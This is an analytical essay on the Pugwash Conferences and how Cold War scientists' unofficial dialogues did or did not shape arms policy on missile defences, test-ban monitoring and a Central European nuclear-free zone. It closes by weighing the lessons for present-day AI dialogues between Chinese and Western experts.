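In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell read out a manifesto in London that he, Albert Einstein and nine others had signed. They called on scientists to meet and discuss the danger of nuclear war. Two years later 22 scientists, four of them Soviet, met in the village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. The Canadian-American businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for the meeting. Kraft and Sachse (2020) write in *The Pugwash Conferences on Science and World Affairs* that a small committee decided whom to invite to each conference, often on the recommendation of someone who had already attended. By 1967 about 430 scientists had been to at least one.

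Several of the Western founders had campaigned against nuclear weapons for years, including Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had resigned from the wartime atomic bomb project. Participants were therefore already sympathetic to the aim of restraining the arms race, but they disagreed about how to do it, and delegates regularly defended their own countries' positions. American and British organisers looked for scientists from both the left and the right, including some with ties to government. After a conference in Moscow in 1960, officials in Washington and London began to see a use for the meetings and sent advisers. Henry Kissinger took part, as did Jerome Wiesner, who became President Kennedy's science adviser.

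The Soviet participants were much closer to their government. The state picked them for their political reliability, and officials briefed them before each conference and questioned them afterwards. Metta Spencer, a sociologist and Pugwash member, writes that an "interpreter" always came along to monitor them and sometimes changed what they said (Spencer (2007), in *Pugwash and the Bomb*). The leading Soviet members also had direct links to the Kremlin. Aleksandr Topchiev and Mikhail Millionshchikov, who each led the Soviet group, were vice-presidents of the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Rotblat recalled in an interview that the Academy was powerful and had some responsibility for military research (Russian Peace and Democracy, *Joseph Rotblat (Pugwash)* (1994)).

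Rotblat and his closest American colleagues were political outsiders at home. In a 1961 report, a US Senate subcommittee called Pugwash a communist front. In Kraft and Sachse's *Science, (Anti-)Communism and Diplomacy* (2020), the historian Paul Rubinson finds that such suspicions also cost the American group money, because funders preferred less controversial causes. In another chapter, Sachse describes how senior American scientists distanced themselves from Eaton, whose friendship with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had become a liability.

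### The argument against missile defences

In the early 1960s both superpowers were developing anti-ballistic missiles to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Some American scientists had concluded that these defences would make both countries less safe. If each country had 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroyed 80% of one side's, that side would still have 200, enough to devastate the attacker's cities, so neither country would gain by attacking.

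Now suppose that one country builds a defence that can stop 200 warheads. If it strikes first, it can stop everything the other side has left. If it waits and the other side strikes first, 800 warheads get through. In a crisis it would therefore have a strong reason to attack at once, and its rival, knowing this, might attack even sooner. The rival would also build more warheads. To get 200 through after losing 80% of its arsenal, it would need *N* warheads, where

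0.2*N* − 200 = 200, so *N* = 2,000.

A purely defensive system would thus lead the other side to double its arsenal.

Millionshchikov did not accept this argument at first. At a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, in January 1964, he argued that the Soviet Union should have missile defences, according to British Pugwash (2025). Later that year, after informal meetings with American scientists, he was more sympathetic to their view. Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of whether unofficial dialogues reduce the risk of war, reports that two Americans who met him before and after this change thought the meetings had caused it. Physics Today's *Arms Control Physics* names Millionshchikov and Lev Artsimovich, the head of the Soviet fusion programme, as the scientists who then helped persuade their government.

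The scientists had to persuade a small group of officials around the party leader, Leonid Brezhnev, and the prime minister, Aleksei Kosygin. Soviet Pugwash members knew people in this group, and some of the members' superiors in Soviet science were close to the leaders. But Rani found very little evidence that any scientist put the argument to Brezhnev or Kosygin directly. If scientists did persuade Kosygin, it took years. At the June 1967 summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, he still rejected President Johnson's proposal to limit missile defences.

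There is better evidence that Soviet officials followed the scientists' debate. At a Pugwash conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits and a military official in the same delegation argued against them, and the leaders learned of the disagreement. That December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller forum that had grown out of Pugwash. Formal negotiations began in 1969. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed each country to defend only two sites, and the two governments cut the limit to one in 1974. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

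Soviet leaders had other reasons to sign. They wanted better relations with Washington, and they may have concluded that missile defcences did not work, which would mean they were giving up very little. They could also have heard the case against missile defences from American officials. Rani thinks it about equally likely that Soviet technical advisers had all lost faith in the technology and that significant optimism remained. The scientists' warnings would have been crucial only if some optimism remained, so the chance that Pugwash changed the decision is at most about one in two. Rani still calls the case a "big win" for Track II diplomacy, and a reader of the study reasonably objected that this fits poorly with the odds. The scientists are much more likely to have made Soviet leaders familiar with the argument than to have determined the outcome.

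### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

The 1986 episode is much better documented. Mikhail Gorbachev, the new Soviet leader, suspended Soviet nuclear tests on 6 August 1985, but the Reagan administration would not join him. American opponents of a test ban had long argued that the Soviets could hide underground explosions by setting them off in huge caverns. Instruments close to the test site would make cheating harder.

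Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist and vice-president of the Academy, connected the American scientists to Gorbachev. He had taken part in the arms control discussions that Pugwash pioneered, accompanied Gorbachev to Britain in December 1984 and become one of his close advisers. In October 1985, at a conference in Copenhagen, Velikhov told the Princeton physicist Frank von Hippel that the Soviet Union would let a foreign group place seismometers around its main test site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan (von Hippel, Cochran and colleagues, *An appreciation*, 2025). Thomas Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, was developing a similar plan.

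Cochran presented his plan at a workshop in Moscow in May 1986. Velikhov had said in Copenhagen that such a project needed nobody's permission, but *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, 2026) reports that he spent the weekend seeking the government's approval before he signed the agreement. It was dated 28 May and provided for three monitoring stations around the main test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the purpose was to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a test ban.

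The Communist Party's Central Committee approved the project on 9 July, the same day the American seismologists arrived in Kazakhstan. The committee's *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) endorses a memo from six officials, including Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze, Defence Minister Sergei Sokolov, the minister in charge of making nuclear weapons, and a deputy head of the KGB, and puts Velikhov in charge of the Soviet team. This fits von Hippel and colleagues' recollection that the plan met strong opposition in the Politburo, but NRDC moved so quickly that the Americans and their equipment were already there by the time opponents could organise.

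Gorbachev had his own reasons to agree. He had already stopped testing and had gained little from it, and American scientists in Kazakhstan would make his offer more credible. The Central Committee told its propaganda department to publish an interview with Velikhov in the party newspaper, *Pravda*, and to put the American scientists on television. An American seismologist told the Los Angeles Times (*UC San Diego Seismologists*) that he strongly suspected the Soviets had motives beyond science. He was almost certainly right, but the Soviets had still made a real concession. Before the 1963 treaty on nuclear testing, their government had refused to allow as many on-site inspections as Washington wanted. Now it let foreigners work within 200 kilometres of a nuclear test site, even though its own scientists had to wait two years to go to Nevada.

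NRDC's chairman, Adrian DeWind, had contacts in the Reagan administration who helped with permits for the equipment, but nobody in the group could persuade the administration to stop testing. In August 1986, the House of Representatives voted to suspend tests above one kiloton if the Soviets continued their own moratorium. Supporters then needed six years to find enough votes in the Senate, whereas the Soviet leadership had approved Velikhov's agreement in six weeks. President George H. W. Bush signed the US law in October 1992.

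### A nuclear-free zone that Bonn did not want

Pugwash had no such success with Germany. In September 1963 a working group at its conference in Dubrovnik proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone covering Poland, Czechoslovakia and both German states. The group wanted Pugwash to appeal to the governments concerned, and criticised West Germany for being reluctant to discuss the idea. A year later, at Karlovy Vary in Czechoslovakia, scientists from Eastern and Western Europe urged West Germany and the former occupying powers to recognise Germany's existing borders.

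European scientists on both sides had agreed on a good deal, but West Germany's chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, thought a nuclear-free zone would undermine his country's place in NATO's defences. No government created one. In her chapter of the volume she edited with Sachse, Kraft writes that the reports revived Western suspicions that the Eastern bloc had too much influence over Pugwash. The reports also contributed to a sense of crisis among Pugwash's leaders, which by 1967 threatened the organisation's future. West Germany accepted the borders in treaties it signed from 1970, but only after Willy Brandt had become chancellor. Kraft leaves open how much access the German scientists had to politicians in either capital.

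### Why some governments listened

The political scientist Peter Haas popularised the term "epistemic community" in 1992 for networks of this kind. Their members are professionals with recognised expertise who share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards of evidence and a policy goal. Officials turn to them when a problem is so technical or unfamiliar that they are unsure what their country's interests are. If Haas is right, the participants' shared beliefs help to explain their influence, though those beliefs also make their agreement poor evidence of wider opinion.

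Emanuel Adler applied the idea to nuclear arms control in the same year. He traced the main concepts to a group of American strategists. Many of them attended a seminar that Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology held around 1960, whose participants included Kissinger, Wiesner and McGeorge Bundy, later Kennedy's national security adviser (Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*). The group had less need to lobby the American government because several members joined it. Adler compared Pugwash to a "switchboard" that connected experts in different countries. This fits the missile-defence case, in which Americans worked out the argument at home and used Pugwash contacts to pass it to Moscow.

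Haas and Adler have more trouble explaining the nuclear-free zone, since the scientists in Dubrovnik also had shared beliefs and a clear goal. One possible explanation is that a physicist has authority on whether a seismometer can detect an explosion, but not on where Germany's borders should run. Another is that Adenauer already knew what he wanted from NATO and did not need advice.

In his 1994 article "Ideas Do Not Float Freely", Thomas Risse-Kappen argued that people promoting foreign ideas must first gain access to a country's political system and then build a domestic coalition strong enough to turn those ideas into policy. He argued that political institutions determine how difficult each step is. In the United States, advocates have many ways to gain access, through Congress, the press, agencies and universities, but their opponents can use them too, so advocates need a broad coalition.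 The Soviet Union offered very few ways to gain access, but an advocate who won over the leader needed far fewer allies.

Matthew Evangelista called this the "paradox of state strength" and developed the idea in his 1999 book *Unarmed Forces*, the main study of how scientists and doctors influenced Soviet arms policy. The same centralised power that shut out most Soviet citizens made Velikhov's advice effective. It also made scientists' influence depend on one person's favour. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, spent years in internal exile after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan.

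The test-monitoring case fits this theory best, because the same small project quickly won approval in Moscow but led to a law in Washington only after years of congressional bargaining. The ABM Treaty shows what an American coalition could look like. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters served several aims, including disarmament, stability and an advantage over the other side. Politicians who wanted an edge over Moscow could therefore support the same text as people who wanted fewer weapons. In Bonn, the scientists had no powerful ally or coalition until the government changed.

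### What the sceptics get right

People who attended Pugwash have often overstated its influence. In a 1972 draft memo to the Academy, Millionshchikov listed six agreements that he thought had come partly from Pugwash proposals, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the convention banning biological weapons. Spencer knows of no independent proof for most of the list, and finds abundant evidence only for the ABM Treaty. Her doubts are more persuasive because she has been a Pugwash member for many years.

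British Pugwash credits a 1962 meeting of American and Soviet scientists for the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. The scientists proposed "black boxes", sealed instruments that would monitor seismic activity from a distance. But seismic monitoring mattered most for underground tests, which the negotiators left out of the treaty. The meeting may have improved the atmosphere or shown that experts could work together, but governments did not adopt its main technical idea.

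Historians have not dismissed the test-ban claim altogether. Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, thought Rubinson's survey of the historical literature made a fairly strong case that Pugwash had influenced national and international politics. Karnofsky was writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which was interested in whether donors could achieve similar influence. Kraft and Sachse are more cautious and call the question of influence "thorny", partly because Pugwash members preferred to discuss sensitive matters in person or by telephone, and governments still keep many nuclear records secret. Claims about Pugwash's influence are therefore hard to check, like those about the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons.

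The accounts of the 1986 agreement also come largely from people who made it, but in this case the Central Committee's resolution confirms the main points, including Velikhov's role and the date of approval.

Officials in Washington distrusted the Pugwash conferences because they worried that Moscow was using them for propaganda, which it often tried to do. But Kraft and Sachse point out that the Soviet members' ties to the Kremlin also made the meetings useful to Western governments as another way to communicate with Soviet leaders. If Moscow had sent only independent-minded scientists with no official connections, Washington might have trusted them more but had less reason to talk to them.

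### The conditions for influence

The three cases suggest what a like-minded circle needs besides agreement.

| | Missile defences | Test monitoring | Nuclear-free Central Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route to a leader | Probable, through Millionshchikov and the Academy | Direct, through Velikhov | None known in Bonn |
| Leader's own reason to agree | Brezhnev wanted a treaty with Washington | Gorbachev wanted support for his test moratorium | Adenauer had reasons to refuse |
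| Repeated contact among participants | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Relevance of scientific expertise | High | High | Limited |
| Cost of agreeing | Low if the defences did not work | Low, since the project was small and easy to end | High, since it would change NATO's defences |

All three cases involved repeated contact, so it cannot explain why one failed. It still mattered, because Millionshchikov changed his mind only after several conversations, and Velikhov would have found it harder to organise the monitoring without American colleagues he already knew. The clearest difference is that the successful proposals suited a leader who already wanted something similar and probably had someone he trusted who could put the idea to him. Rani reaches a similar conclusion, emphasising good connections, trust and a moment when the government was already interested.

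These conditions also reduce the credit the scientists can take. A leader looking for an arms control success might have found another route to one. The scientists had the most effect on the form of the policy, such as limits on defensive weapons or seismometers in place of inspectors, and probably less on whether the leader wanted an agreement.

Three cases cannot show which conditions are necessary. The history also has a selection effect, because researchers study Pugwash for its fame, and it is famous partly because people think it succeeded. A reader of Rani's study suggested comparing Pugwash with a similar conference or listing every major Track II dialogue. Either would give a better idea of how often such meetings achieve nothing.

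### How far writers on AI take the comparison

Guest and colleagues cite Pugwash as a precedent for the closer government ties of Chinese participants in AI dialogues. Judging by the Cold War evidence, those ties could also make the Chinese participants more useful to persuade than the others.

Evangelista was discussing nuclear weapons, not AI, and was unsure how much of the Soviet experience applies to China. He asked whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access that Soviet scientists had, and whether China's leaders could follow their advice if the security establishment objected. He noted that unofficial contact between Americans and Soviets was rare, which made the scientists' meetings special. Chinese and American experts have had many more ways to meet.

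Gardels presents Pugwash as a model for IDAIS and sees the same split, in both nuclear weapons and AI, between the scientists who first developed the technology and the people who went on to exploit it. But he observes that technology companies are spending billions on AI, and that this spending, together with governments' security concerns, has put the least cautious people in charge of its development. The Soviet state owned the test site at Semipalatinsk, so Gorbachev's government could open it by passing a resolution. If scientists persuaded a president to restrain advanced AI, the president would still have to get private companies to comply.
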